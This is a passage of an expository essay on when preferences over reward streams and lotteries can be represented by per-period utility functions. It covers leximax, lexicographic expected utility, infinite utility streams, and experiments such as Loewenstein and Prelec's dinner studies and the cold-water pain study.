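T[(T + 1)^(n−j−1) + … + (T + 1) + 1] = (T + 1)^(n−j) − 1,

so it is still ahead by at least 1.

Discounting over a finite number of periods may change the utility values needed, but a per-period utility can still represent leximax on shares. Finitely many streams have finitely many possible shares, so there is a smallest positive gap g between two possible shares of the same reward. The function u(r_k) = M^(n−k) represents the ranking for any M above 1/g. With equal weights, g is 1/T, so M = T + 1 is large enough.

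### No function works for every horizon

Now suppose the person uses leximax for streams of any length and we want one u for all of them. This u must be increasing, because leximax ranks a stream higher whenever the reward in any one period improves. Write b, m and w for the best, middling and worst rewards. For every N, leximax ranks one best reward followed by N worst ones above N + 1 middling ones, so u must satisfy u(b) − u(m) > N(u(m) − u(w)). Because u(m) > u(w), this fails when N is large enough, so no u represents all these preferences, as we saw at the end of the section on several preferences.

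The utilities 121, 11 and 1 still work for eleven periods. Over twelve periods, one best reward and eleven worst ones total 132, the same as twelve middling ones. Over thirteen, the middling rewards total 143, while one best reward and twelve worst ones total only 133. If the best reward has a larger utility, the same failure occurs after more periods.

A single formula can still give every whole stream a number. If a stream has a best rewards and b middling ones, let

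V = a + b/(b + 1).

The fraction stays below 1, so no number of middling rewards can make up for one best reward. For every length, V represents leximax among streams of that length. But V isn't a sum of per-period utilities, because the first middling reward adds 1/2 and the second adds only 1/6.

### Lotteries and the failure of continuity

Lotteries cause the same trouble within a single period. Compare a middling reward for sure with a lottery that gives the best reward with probability ε and the worst otherwise. Leximax applied to probabilities prefers the lottery for every positive ε. Expected utility favours the middling reward once ε is below

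[u(m) − u(w)] / [u(b) − u(w)],

which is 1/12 for the utilities 121, 11 and 1. In a ten-period stream with equal weights, the best reward cannot have a positive share below a tenth, but there is no smallest positive probability. Endless streams with discounting have no smallest share either, since the best reward can come arbitrarily late.

When rewards can be random, even a real-valued function V on whole lotteries cannot represent leximax. For each probability p strictly between 0 and 1, consider two lotteries that give the best reward with probability p, where the first otherwise gives the worst reward and the second otherwise gives the middling one. Leximax prefers the second, so V must give it a higher value, which leaves an interval between the two values. Leximax also prefers either lottery with a larger p to both lotteries with a smaller p, so the intervals for different p do not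 overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so each p would have a different rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of p and only countably many rational numbers.

Leximax violates continuity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that requires some mixture of the best and worst rewards to be exactly as good as the middling one. Under leximax, any mixture with a positive chance of the best reward is better than the middling reward, and a mixture with no chance of the best reward is worse.

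For sums over periods, the corresponding condition is the *Archimedean property*, which requires that any improvement, repeated often enough, outweigh any other improvement. Leximax violates this property because changing a worst reward to a middling one is an improvement, but no number of such changes outweighs changing a single worst reward to a best one.

### Ordered lists of utilities

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 what remains of expected utility without continuity. If preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, we can still represent them by expected utilities, but each utility is an ordered list of numbers. Of two lists, the greater is the one with the larger entry at the first place where they differ. For leximax with three rewards, two entries are enough:

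u(b) = (1, 0), u(m) = (0, 1), u(w) = (0, 0).

The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is then the probability of the best reward, and the second is the probability of the middling one. For a stream, the entries are the shares of time in which these rewards occur. Later entries matter only when the earlier ones tie, so adding a multiple of an earlier entry to a later one doesn't change the ranking. For example, setting u(b) to (1, 100) gives the same ranking.

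*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives Hausner's theorem more simply. It also explains the hierarchy among the entries by sorting the gaps between options into classes.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend the theorem to sequential decisions. They keep Hausner's three axioms and add memorylessness, which here means that a shared past either leaves the ranking of futures unchanged or ends the process, so that the future no longer matters. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is

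u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

This has the same form as the result for single numbers, except that r(e) is a list and the multiplier Γ(e) is a matrix. Through this matrix, higher-priority entries of the future can affect lower-priority entries of the total, but not the other way round.

Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the lists, but Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two entries are enough. Suppose one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it, while preferences among lotteries over safe outcomes remain continuous. The terrible outcome then has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome o has utility (0, u′(o)) for some ordinary utility function u′. The agent first minimises the probability of disaster and uses expected utility only to choose between equally safe options. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*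 proves a similar theorem and, for complete preferences, deduces it directly from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

In the sequential version, the reward for each step is multiplied by the chance that the rest of the sequence stays safe. A step worth 10, followed by a future with a 10% chance of disaster, contributes 9 to the second entry. In a four-step example, an agent in one state gives up a large reward because the path to it is riskier, but goes for the reward from another state, where both directions are equally risky.

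Such an agent has a policy that is best from every starting state, depends only on the current state and never randomises, provided there are finitely many states and actions and the diagonal entries of every multiplier are below 1. Agents that maximise one quantity subject to a limit on another can lack such a policy. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which those limits violate and ordered lists do not.

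However, their proof does not directly cover the case with one terrible outcome, where the multiplier on the first entry is exactly 1 because a disaster counts the same whenever it happens. Strict priority also has limited practical appeal. If almost every pair of options differs slightly in risk, the second entry almost never affects the choice, and the agent gives up any amount of reward for a tiny gain in safety. The paper restricts lexicographic goals to cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and acknowledges that such cases may be less common in practice.

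### Additive utility without real numbers

We can reach the same kind of representation without lotteries. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, considers endless streams with any set of possible rewards. The ranking must compare any two streams that differ in only finitely many periods. It is separable and indifferent to swapping rewards between periods exactly when some per-period function u gives

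x is at least as good as y when Σ [u(x_t) − u(y_t)] ≥ 0.

The values of u belong to a *linearly ordered abelian group* and need not be real numbers. Such a group is a set whose elements can be added, subtracted and compared, where adding the same element to both sides of a comparison never reverses it. The real numbers form such a group, and so do ordered lists of a given length.

The theorem doesn't need to assume continuity because an endless stream always has unused periods. A trade is a change in finitely many rewards. If two trades are both improvements, the person can make them in non-overlapping sets of periods. Separability ensures that neither trade affects the value of the other, so by transitivity making both is an improvement.

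The previous section's ranking of five days, which was separable but had no additive representation, can't arise here. It had no such representation because it included several strict preferences whose two sides added up to the same totals. With enough periods, someone could make all those trades in separate periods, and the result would be a rearrangement of the original stream. They would have to find it both strictly better than the original and equally good. Pivato's proof builds the group from the trades, treating two trades as the same when the person is indifferent between them.

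For leximax with arbitrary amounts of money, the utility of an amount is a tally with a single mark at that amount. Adding the tallies for a finite set of periods shows how many times each amount occurs. One tally is greater than another if it has more marks at the highest amount where they differ. Pivato gives the mirror image, the leximin ranking, which compares the worst rewards first.

He also proves that u can be real-valued exactly when the ranking has the Archimedean property. Otherwise, by Hahn's embedding theorem, the values of u can be lexicographically ordered lists of real numbers, possibly infinitely long.

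It is not obvious that a ranking ought to have the Archimedean property. If the positions in a stream stand for people instead of periods, the property implies that enough lives barely worth living outweigh any finite population of excellent ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Without the property, some improvement to a single life outweighs moderate happiness for any number of people, which Pivato finds equally repugnant. A real-valued u with no upper limit has almost the same defect, because for any given number of moderately happy people some single life is worth more. A bounded real-valued u avoids that defect but still implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

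### Endless streams with equal weights

So far, the representation has failed because some rewards outweighed others without limit. Infinite streams cause a different problem, even when each reward is a number. Economists usually study it by treating each period as a generation and the reward as that generation's welfare. They require two properties that any equally weighted sum has over a finite horizon. Under *strong Pareto*, a stream improves when at least one generation gains and none loses. Under *finite anonymity*, swapping the rewards of any two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.

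The number of swaps must be finite. The streams (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) each contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so an infinite rearrangement turns one into the other. Indifference to all rearrangements would make them equally good, but strong Pareto makes the second better.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that even finite anonymity is incompatible with strong Pareto and continuity for a complete and transitive ranking, if the distance between two streams is the largest difference in any one period. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such a ranking can satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity if continuity is dropped. He started with a partial ranking in which x is at least as good as y if, after some finite rearrangement of y, x is at least as good in every period. He then used a theorem of set theory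 to extend it to a complete ranking. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004), in *The Possibility of Ordering Infinite Utility Streams*, add that every complete ranking satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity is an extension of this partial ranking.

Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, showed that none of these rankings has a real-valued representation. Two possible rewards, 0 and 1, are enough for the proof:

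1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q_1, q_2, q_3 and so on.
2. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that gives 1 in period n if q_n is below r, and 0 otherwise.
3. Change one of the zeros in x(r) to a 1 and call the result y(r). By strong Pareto, y(r) is better than x(r).
4. Take any s above r. The stream x(s) has all the ones in x(r) and infinitely many more. It may lack the one that we added to make y(r), but then we can move that 1 to a period where x(s) has a 1 and x(r) does not. By finite anonymity the move makes no difference, and by strong Pareto x(s) is better than the result.

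Any function W that represents the ranking must therefore leave a gap between W(x(r)) and W(y(r)), and the gaps for different values of r cannot overlap. As with leximax on lotteries, each gap would have to contain a different fraction, but there are more gaps than fractions, so no such W exists.

Diamond's result follows from this one. If the ranking were continuous, then for rewards between 0 and 1, every stream would be exactly as good as some constant stream, by the argument the previous section used for finite streams. That constant would then be a real-valued utility for the whole stream, which the proof rules out.

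### Comparing sums of differences

An endless stream can lack a number even though every reward in it has one. Under the *overtaking criterion*, x is better than y if the running total

Σ_{t≤T} [u(x_t) − u(y_t)]

is positive from some date T onward. Here u is an ordinary real-valued per-period utility function, and every period counts equally. The criterion never needs the total for either stream, which may be infinite, because it compares only the differences.

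*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no real-valued function on whole streams respects the overtaking criterion, even if u(r) = r. The proof adapts the one above, but its main step uses a weaker condition, under which x is better only if it gives more in infinitely many periods and less in at most finitely many. Changing a single 0 to a 1 is then not enough to make y(r) better, so the proof changes infinitely many zeros, in periods whose fractions approach r from above.

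The four cases so far separate the two kinds of failure:

| Ranking | Real number for each stream or lottery | Real-valued utility for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leximax, three rewards, ten periods | Yes | Yes |
| Leximax, three rewards, every finite horizon | Yes | No |
| Leximax, lotteries over three rewards | No | No |
| Overtaking, endless streams | No | Yes |

The overtaking criterion leaves some pairs of streams unranked. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) gives an example in which one choice leads to the rewards (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and another to (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …). The running total of the differences alternates forever between 2 − c and −c, so neither stream overtakes the other if c is between 0 and 2.

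Average overtaking ranks the two choices by the long-run average of the running totals. Here that average is 1 − c, so the first choice is at least as good when c is at most 1. Jonsson shows that the criterion ranks every pair of reward streams that arise from finitely many states and actions under policies that depend only on the current state. Comparing the average reward per period instead would give every such stream a real number, but that number would not depend on c, however large, so the comparison would violate strong Pareto.

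Pivato obtains a complete ranking of all endless streams by extending the number system so that totals can be infinite or infinitesimal. Constructing these totals requires an ultrafilter, which in effect specifies what counts as the typical behaviour of the finite sums. Different ultrafilters give opposite rankings of some streams, and the person's preferences over finite changes don't determine which one to use.

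Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that a complete ranking can satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity and still be indifferent only between finite rearrangements of the same stream. Suppose we generate two streams of zeros and ones by flipping a fair coin separately for each period of each stream. One stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, so the probability that the other is among them is zero, and the ranking strictly prefers one of the two streams with probability one.

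This corrects William Zame, who claimed in 2007 that any strict preference that treats generations equally must leave a very large set of pairs unranked. He showed that the set of pairs ranked one way contains no measurable subset of positive size, and neither does the set ranked the other way. He then inferred that the union of the two sets contains no such subset either, which does not follow when the sets are not measurable.

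But nobody can use the new ranking to look up an answer, because its existence proof relies on a strong form of the axiom of choice. Greinecker and Nielsen cite several results showing that weaker forms are not enough. Bossert and colleagues argue that continuity and representability are technical requirements, not ethical ones, so failing them is no serious defect. They also point out that some of these rankings violate the requirements only for streams that differ in infinitely many periods. This is a good reason not to reject a ranking merely because no real-valued function represents it, but it does not give a rule for comparing the remaining pairs.

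### Finite horizons and bounded stakes

One could argue that none of these failures can occur in practice, because real decisions have finite horizons and bounded stakes. This is right for leximax with a fixed list of rewards if someone can name a longest possible horizon. The function for that horizon also represents leximax on all shorter ones, because the counts are still valid digits.

It is less convincing for choices with no known end date. In Jonsson's example with c = 1, the first choice is ahead by 1 if the process stops after an odd number of periods and behind by 1 if it stops after an even number, so knowing only that the process stops at some point is not enough to determine which choice is better.

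Bounding the rewards does not help either if they can vary continuously. Suppose there are two periods and rewards lie between 0 and 2. For every m between 1 and 2, leximax ranks (m, 1) above (m, 0), and ranks both below any stream with a larger first reward. Assigning real numbers to these streams would require the same non-overlapping gaps as before, so leximax cannot be represented even by a utility function on whole streams.

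Because money comes in smallest units, a utility function can represent the ranking, but its values span an enormous range. If monthly pay is a whole number of dollars up to 10,000 and a career lasts 480 months, the formula gives the highest pay a utility of 481^10,000, a number with 26,822 digits. No other function can grow much more slowly, because if u(0) = 0, each amount above one dollar must have more than 480 times the utility of the amount one dollar lower.

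With lotteries, the reply works only if there is a smallest difference in probability between options. Suppose an agent puts avoiding disaster first, and the utilities of safe outcomes range from 0 to 100. If the risks of disaster from any two available options are either equal or at least one in a million apart, a penalty of more than 100 million for disaster reproduces the agent's ranking with real numbers. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that single-number rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Their theorems concern rewards that someone must specify before knowing which options the environment will offer.

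Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 200 million, and a new option then lowers the risk by one in a billion but reduces other utility by 100. The lower risk is worth only 0.2 under this penalty, so the agent with single-number rewards turns the option down, while an agent that puts safety first takes it.

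## Experiments on whether people's preferences fit a per-period utility function

The simplest experiments offer people the same rewards in different orders. If every period has equal weight, a strict preference for one order rules out a per-period utility function, but unequal weights may still allow one.

### Preferring rewards that improve

When George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman asked people in 1991 to choose between two five-year salaries, 83% preferred one that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. An increasing u can represent this choice if later years get more weight. Ordinary discounting gives them less, so the falling salary has the higher total utility. The falling salary is also better financially, because anyone who wants their spending to rise can save some of the early pay.

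Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found a pattern that rising weights cannot explain. They asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners, and 82 of them preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of these 82, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when offered both dinners, a month apart, 57% chose to have the Greek one first. If the French dinner has the highest utility, wanting it sooner in the first choice requires the earlier month to have more weight, while putting the Greek dinner first in the second requires it to have less. The two shares add to 137%, so at least 37% of these students made both choices.

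Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. This result is stronger evidence against a per-period utility function. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so both questions offer practically the same two streams, yet mentioning the dinner at home changed the preference. No utility function on streams can represent opposite answers to what is practically the same choice.

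They also asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and one with friends. When the two visits were on consecutive weekends, 90% put the aunt first if the visits began immediately, and 83% if they began in six months. When one visit was this weekend and the other was in six months, only 52% put the aunt first.

Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that the current weekend must have more weight than the one in six months, even though each weekend has less weight than the next. The majority answers do not quite imply this, since 25 of the 48 people put the aunt first across the long gap. But at least 10 people must have put the aunt first in both neighbouring pairs and the friends first across the gap. Unequal weights can fit these people's answers too, for example 1 and 1.1 for the first two weekends and 0.8 and 0.9 for the two in six months. Such weights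 fail only if these people would also put the aunt first in every pair of neighbouring weekends in between, because the weights would then have to rise from each weekend to the next over the whole six months.

Another 101 visitors said when they would use two coupons for fancy dinners. The median delay chosen for the second dinner was more than three times as long among people who had to use the coupons within two years as among people who had no deadline. A deadline only removes late dates, so it should not make anyone with a fixed ranking of dates wait longer. Loewenstein and Prelec propose that people took the deadline as suggesting an interval over which to spread the dinners.

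### Spreading good rewards out

A direct test of separability changes a reward that both streams share. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 museum visitors to choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Weekend 4 | Weekend 5 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | home | home | home | home | 12% |
| B | home | home | French | home | home | 88% |
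| C | French | home | home | home | lobster | 51% |
| D | home | home | French | home | lobster | 49% |

The two questions differ only in the lobster dinner, which comes on the same weekend in C and D. Separability therefore requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C. At least 20 of the 51 visitors chose B and C. Neither time weights nor a separate utility function for each weekend can explain that pair of choices. The even split between C and D might mean that many people were indifferent between them, but anyone who was indifferent and strictly preferred B to A would also violate separability.

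One repair is to let rewards in neighbouring periods affect each other, as David Bell did in 1977 with a utility function for streams. A general sum of this kind is

V(x) = Σ u_t(x_t) + Σ f_t(x_t, x_{t+1}),

where f_t is the extra value of having two particular rewards in a row. This could explain a similar result from 37 Yale undergraduates, who chose among three-weekend streams. In their version, the later date for the French dinner was right next to the lobster dinner, so a low value for that pair could make people choose the earlier date. Loewenstein and Prelec designed the five-weekend version to exclude this explanation. Everyone eats at home on the fourth weekend, so adding the lobster dinner changes the same neighbouring pair in both streams, and its effect cancels.

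Their own repair compares the whole past with the whole future. For a stream of n periods with utilities u_t, let d_t be the utility that the person would have received by the end of period t if the total had been spread evenly, minus the utility actually received by then. A positive d_t means that the remaining periods are better on average than those so far. The value of the stream is

V = Σ u_t + β Σ d_t + σ Σ |d_t|.

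A positive β represents a preference for improvement, and a negative σ represents a preference for even spreading. Only the σ term violates separability, because when σ is zero the formula is a weighted sum in which period t has the weight 1 + β(t − (n + 1)/2). With five periods and β = 0.28, the weights rise from 0.44 to 1.56.

To estimate β and σ, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 52 visitors to rate 30 streams from 1 to 10. Each stream contained one very enjoyable weekend (2), two moderately enjoyable ones (1) and two boring ones (0). Because the streams differ only in the order of the weekends, a per-period utility function with equal weights gives them all the same value. The visitors rated (1, 0, 1, 0, 2) highest, with an average of 7.3, and (2, 1, 1, 0, 0) lowest, with an average of 3.3. The steadily improving (0, 0, 1, 1, 2) averaged only 6.1. The estimated β was positive for 40 people,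 and the estimated σ was negative for 35.

With the moderately enjoyable weekend fixed halfway between the other two, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for geometric weights that could rise over time, and 0.08 for geometric weights that could not. Most of the improvement over standard discounting therefore came from letting later periods count for more, which a per-period utility function can also do. The formula has an additional parameter, and the comparison did not include weights that vary freely from period to period.

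A second study, with 57 visitors, tested separability on more streams. Under separability, someone who ranks (1, 0, 0, 1, 2) above (2, 0, 0, 1, 1) should also rank (1, 0, 2, 1, 2) above (2, 0, 2, 1, 1), because the two streams in each pair have the same third weekend. Loewenstein and Prelec compared such rankings for each of the five positions and rejected separability in all but the first. When the last weekend was boring, streams that began 1, 1, 0, 2 had an average rank of 5.5 on a scale where 8 is best, and those that began 2, 1, 1, 0 averaged 2.5. When the last weekend was very enjoyable, the averages were 4.1 and 3.8.

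The formula does not explain all these results with one type of person. Loewenstein and Prelec expected the taste for improvement to be stronger than the taste for spreading, meaning β > −σ > 0, and 22 of the 52 people in the rating study fit that pattern. But under the formula, anyone who fits it prefers D to C, however good the lobster dinner is. Choosing C requires a taste for spreading that is stronger than the taste for improvement.

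### A longer painful episode with a milder end

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had subjects experience both streams before choosing, whereas Loewenstein and Prelec's subjects imagined their weekends. In one trial, 32 male students at the University of California held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the longer trial first. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. In a replication without continuous ratings of discomfort, 24 of 37 did.

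We can compare the trials over the same 90 seconds by adding 30 seconds out of the water to the shorter one. The trials are then equally painful for the first 60 seconds, and the shorter one is better for the last 30. The shorter trial therefore has higher total utility for any increasing u and any positive time weights, so no such u can represent a choice of the longer one. That choice also conflicts with Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's theorem on momentary experience. Under the theorem's conditions, adding a neutral half-minute to the shorter trial does not change how good the episode is, and replacing that half-minute with pain cannot make it better.

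A rule that averages moments instead of adding them can fit the students' choice. Kahneman and colleagues propose that people judge an episode mainly by its worst moment and its last. On a discomfort scale from 0 to 14, the students averaged 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and discomfort then fell by 2.65 in the longer one. If discomfort was worst at 60 seconds, the average of the worst and last ratings is about 8.4 for the shorter trial and about 7 for the longer one.

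The individual ratings support this explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and only 5 of them chose it. In a related study of colonoscopies lasting from 4 to 69 minutes, patients' later judgements of the procedure were not significantly related to its length.

### Independence under risk

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Of the group, 80% chose the certain amount. When the same group chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000, so at least 45% must have made both choices. These are the common-ratio choices, which no expected-utility function can represent together as strict preferences, as the section on several preferences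 showed.

The prizes were hypothetical and large (3,000 pounds was about a family's median monthly income), which may have affected the results. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 81 experiments on the Allais paradox, a related violation of independence. The review describes the paradox as fragile and finds it mostly when probabilities are very small or when payoffs are high and hypothetical.

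Dembo and colleagues wanted to know how large violations of independence are compared with violations of more basic conditions. They gave 168 students at two Californian universities 50 budgets each. Students spent each budget on tokens, each of which would pay in one of three equally likely states, at prices that varied from budget to budget. The computer then picked one of the student's 50 decisions and one state at random, and paid the student for the tokens held in that state. Because the three states are equally likely, expected utility has the same form here as the value of a stream of three equally weighted periods.

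For each student, the researchers calculated how far the budgets must shrink (Afriat's efficiency index) under three increasingly strict requirements:

| What must explain the choices | Students who pass exactly | Students with an index above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Any continuous, increasing utility function on whole bundles of tokens | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| One that also ranks dominating bundles higher | 0% | 28.0% |
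| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

The students' scores on the index for dominance were, on average, 12.5% of their budgets below a perfect score, and requiring expected utility as well lowered the scores by another 2.3%. For 143 of the 168 students, the loss from violating ordering or dominance was larger than the additional loss from violating independence, and for 125 it was at least twice as large. A student violates dominance, for example, by buying fewer tokens for a state where tokens are cheaper.

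This does not imply that the students obeyed independence, because shrinking the budgets enough to remove violations of dominance may also remove violations of independence. To address this, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who choose at random but have similar dominance scores. The simulated people needed larger further budget reductions than the students did. Among those with dominance scores above 0.95, whose budgets had shrunk too little to mask many violations, the loss from ordering or dominance exceeded the further loss from independence for 65.5% of the students but only 4.2% of the simulated people.

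The result held for 88.9% of 956 people in similar experiments with two equally likely states. But in a small sample of 46 people who faced unequal probabilities, the two kinds of violation were about equally important. This exception matters for the common-ratio choices, which depend on changing the probabilities.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about reward streams, because each student received the payment from only one state, not three rewards in sequence. Someone could satisfy expected utility in this experiment and still want to space out good dinners.

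### Rewards that are good or bad together

Experiments on correlation combine risk with time. In the earlier example, lottery A gave an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0), and lottery B gave an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10). Any weighted sum of per-period utilities gives the two lotteries the same value. People who prefer B are *correlation averse*, meaning they would rather be sure of one good reward and one bad one than risk two bad ones for a chance at two good ones.

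*Intertemporal utility and correlation aversion* reports that experimental subjects were correlation averse over lotteries on income in different periods. Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2024) had participants divide a budget among payments that depended on the date and a random state. A correlation-averse participant who buys a large early payment in one state tends to buy the late payment in the other state. Lanier and colleagues found widespread violations of indifference to correlation and strong evidence of aversion to it.

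A third lottery uses a separate coin for each period, which gives a neutral point for comparison. It produces each of the streams (10, 10), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0) with probability 1/4, as does an even mixture of A and B. Under expected utility, its value is therefore halfway between the values of A and B, so anyone who dislikes positive correlation must like negative correlation by the same amount. With U(x) = √(x₁ + x₂), for example, the values are about 2.24 for A, 2.70 for separate coins and 3.16 for B.

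Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measure attitudes toward positive and negative correlation separately, because the two can differ when people violate expected utility. On average, their subjects disliked positive correlation and liked negative correlation.

These results rule out using one sum across both periods and states, but people could still have a per-period utility function for streams received with certainty, as the person with U(x) = √(x₁ + x₂) does.

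The finding is also hard to interpret when the rewards are money, because someone who can save may treat B as a certain total of 10 and A as a gamble between 20 and 0. Ordinary risk aversion would then be enough to explain choosing B. In long experiments, the lotteries may also differ in how early people learn what they will receive, and some people value knowing early.

### Redescribing the rewards

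A defender of per-period utility can reply that the experimenters recorded the wrong rewards. Someone who waits for a French dinner may enjoy looking forward to it and remembering it, and may enjoy the dinner itself more after weeks of plain meals. A record that lists only "home, home, French" leaves these benefits out.

Simple forms of anticipation and memory don't require new rewards. Suppose that a reward also gives a fraction a of its utility in every earlier period, as anticipation, and a fraction m in every later one, as memory. The total over n periods is

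Σ [1 + a(t − 1) + m(n − t)] u(x_t).

This is a weighted sum in which later periods have more weight if a is larger than m. It can explain a preference for improvement, but it is still separable, so it cannot explain why the lobster dinner affects when people want to have the French one.

Anticipation does not fully explain the preference for improvement either. People can look forward to a single French dinner as easily as to one that follows a Greek dinner. But only 20% of the Harvard students delayed the single French dinner, while 57% put it last when they were having both dinners. Loewenstein and Prelec attribute the difference partly to contrast, because people adapt to what they have had and dislike a decline more than they like an improvement.

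To include contrast, we can define a reward as a pair of consecutive dinners, such as "French after home" or "French after lobster". With three kinds of dinner, this gives nine rewards instead of three. A per-period utility function on these pairs is a special case of the sum with neighbouring terms, and the five-weekend choices are inconsistent with it. A defender of per-period utility can respond by including two or three earlier dinners in each reward.

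If each reward's description includes the whole stream, two different streams have no rewards in common, so separability never applies. The function is then as flexible as a score for whole histories, and no choice can conflict with it. The formula still holds but no longer makes predictions, because we can't infer the value of a French dinner in one stream from its value in another.

A redescription remains testable if researchers measure the added reward independently of the choice. Students in the cold-water experiment rated their discomfort during each trial, and the ratings showed that the preferred trial contained more of it. Researchers could ask people each day how much they are enjoying the thought of a coming dinner. They could also tell only some people about the dinner in advance. If anticipation explains the preference for a late dinner, people who will not know about it beforehand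 should have no reason to want it late.

### Preferences and mistakes

In the cold-water experiment, the omitted reward might be a better memory. Kahneman and colleagues reject this explanation. None of the students' comments mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. On average, the students rated the longer trial as causing less discomfort overall, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more. Six thought it was the shorter trial. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant, and that the choice was a mistake.

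People may make the same choice by mistake or because they have a considered preference for milder endings. One way to distinguish the two is to show people that their choices conflict with an axiom and let them reconsider. In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais put a set of choices to Leonard Savage, who had founded a theory of expected utility. As Dembo and colleagues recount, Savage first violated his own axioms, then called his answers a mistake and corrected them. Someone else might keep the same answers and reject the axiom.

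Reconsidering does not always settle the matter. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a doctor who could add a period of diminishing pain to a procedure so that patients remember it as less unpleasant. They expect that few patients would agree to this in advance, but that most who had experienced both versions would choose the longer one again. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treats this conflict as a moral problem for doctors, because prolonging the procedure causes more pain but makes patients judge it less bad overall. A patient could refuse the longer version knowing that it contains more pain, and still choose it after experiencing both.

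## What an agent's choices reveal about the values behind them

Choice 1, the preference for (2, 2, 6) over (1, 7, 2), requires

u(10) − 5u(5) + 4u(0) > 0.

If we plot the three unknown utilities as a point in space, the functions that satisfy this inequality fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. An observer learns from the choice which side u is on, but not the utility of any reward. Many very different functions lie on the same side, as the earlier example with four rewards showed.

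### Narrowing the range

With u(10) = 1 and u(0) = 0, Choice 1 implies that u(5) < 0.2. If the same person also prefers ten rewards of 5 to one reward of 10 and nine of 0, then u(5) > 0.1, so the two choices together place u(5) between 0.1 and 0.2.

More questions narrow the range for u(5) further. If the person would rather have seven 5s and three 0s than one 10 and nine 0s, u(5) is above 1/7. If they would rather have the single 10 than six 5s and four 0s, it is below 1/6. With ten equally weighted periods, no further comparison can narrow the range. Each comparison of two ten-period streams tests u(5) against a fraction whose denominator is at most 10, and no such fraction lies between 1/7 and 1/6, so even the person's complete ranking of ten-period streams would not determine u(5) exactly.

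Lotteries remove this limit. The observer can ask the agent to choose between ten 5s for certain and a gamble that gives either ten 10s or ten 0s, with the chance of the 10s set at the middle of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers shrink a width of 0.1 to about 0.0001. But this assumes that the same u ranks both certain streams and gambles, which the experiments on correlation give some reason to doubt.

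An observer may have to act while a wide range of functions still fits the observations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these functions the feasible set. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary function from this set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option whose largest possible loss across the set is smallest.

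Suppose we know only that u(5) is between 0.1 and 0.2, and must choose for the person between one 10 with nine 0s and six 5s with four 0s. The first stream has an average utility of 0.1, and the second has between 0.06 and 0.12. Choosing the first loses at most 0.02, while choosing the second could lose up to 0.04, so the rule selects the first. If a possible loss of 0.02 is acceptable, we can stop asking questions, because this decision does not depend on the exact value of u(5).

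### A function that prefers worse rewards

No increasing utility function fits both Choice 1 and Choice 2, but some decreasing ones do, such as the function with u(10) = −4.5, u(5) = −1 and u(0) = 0. An adviser who relied on this function would recommend ten 0s, which is the worst stream available if the person prefers larger rewards.

There are less drastic explanations, and further questions can separate them:

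| Explanation | Question to ask | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person prefers worse rewards | Ten 10s or ten 0s? | Ten 0s |
| The person made a mistake | The same two questions, many times | Answers vary, and the opposite ones are more common |
| The person's tastes changed | Choice 1 again, after Choice 2 | (1, 7, 2) this time |
| The order of rewards matters | The same streams, rearranged | Answers change with the arrangement |

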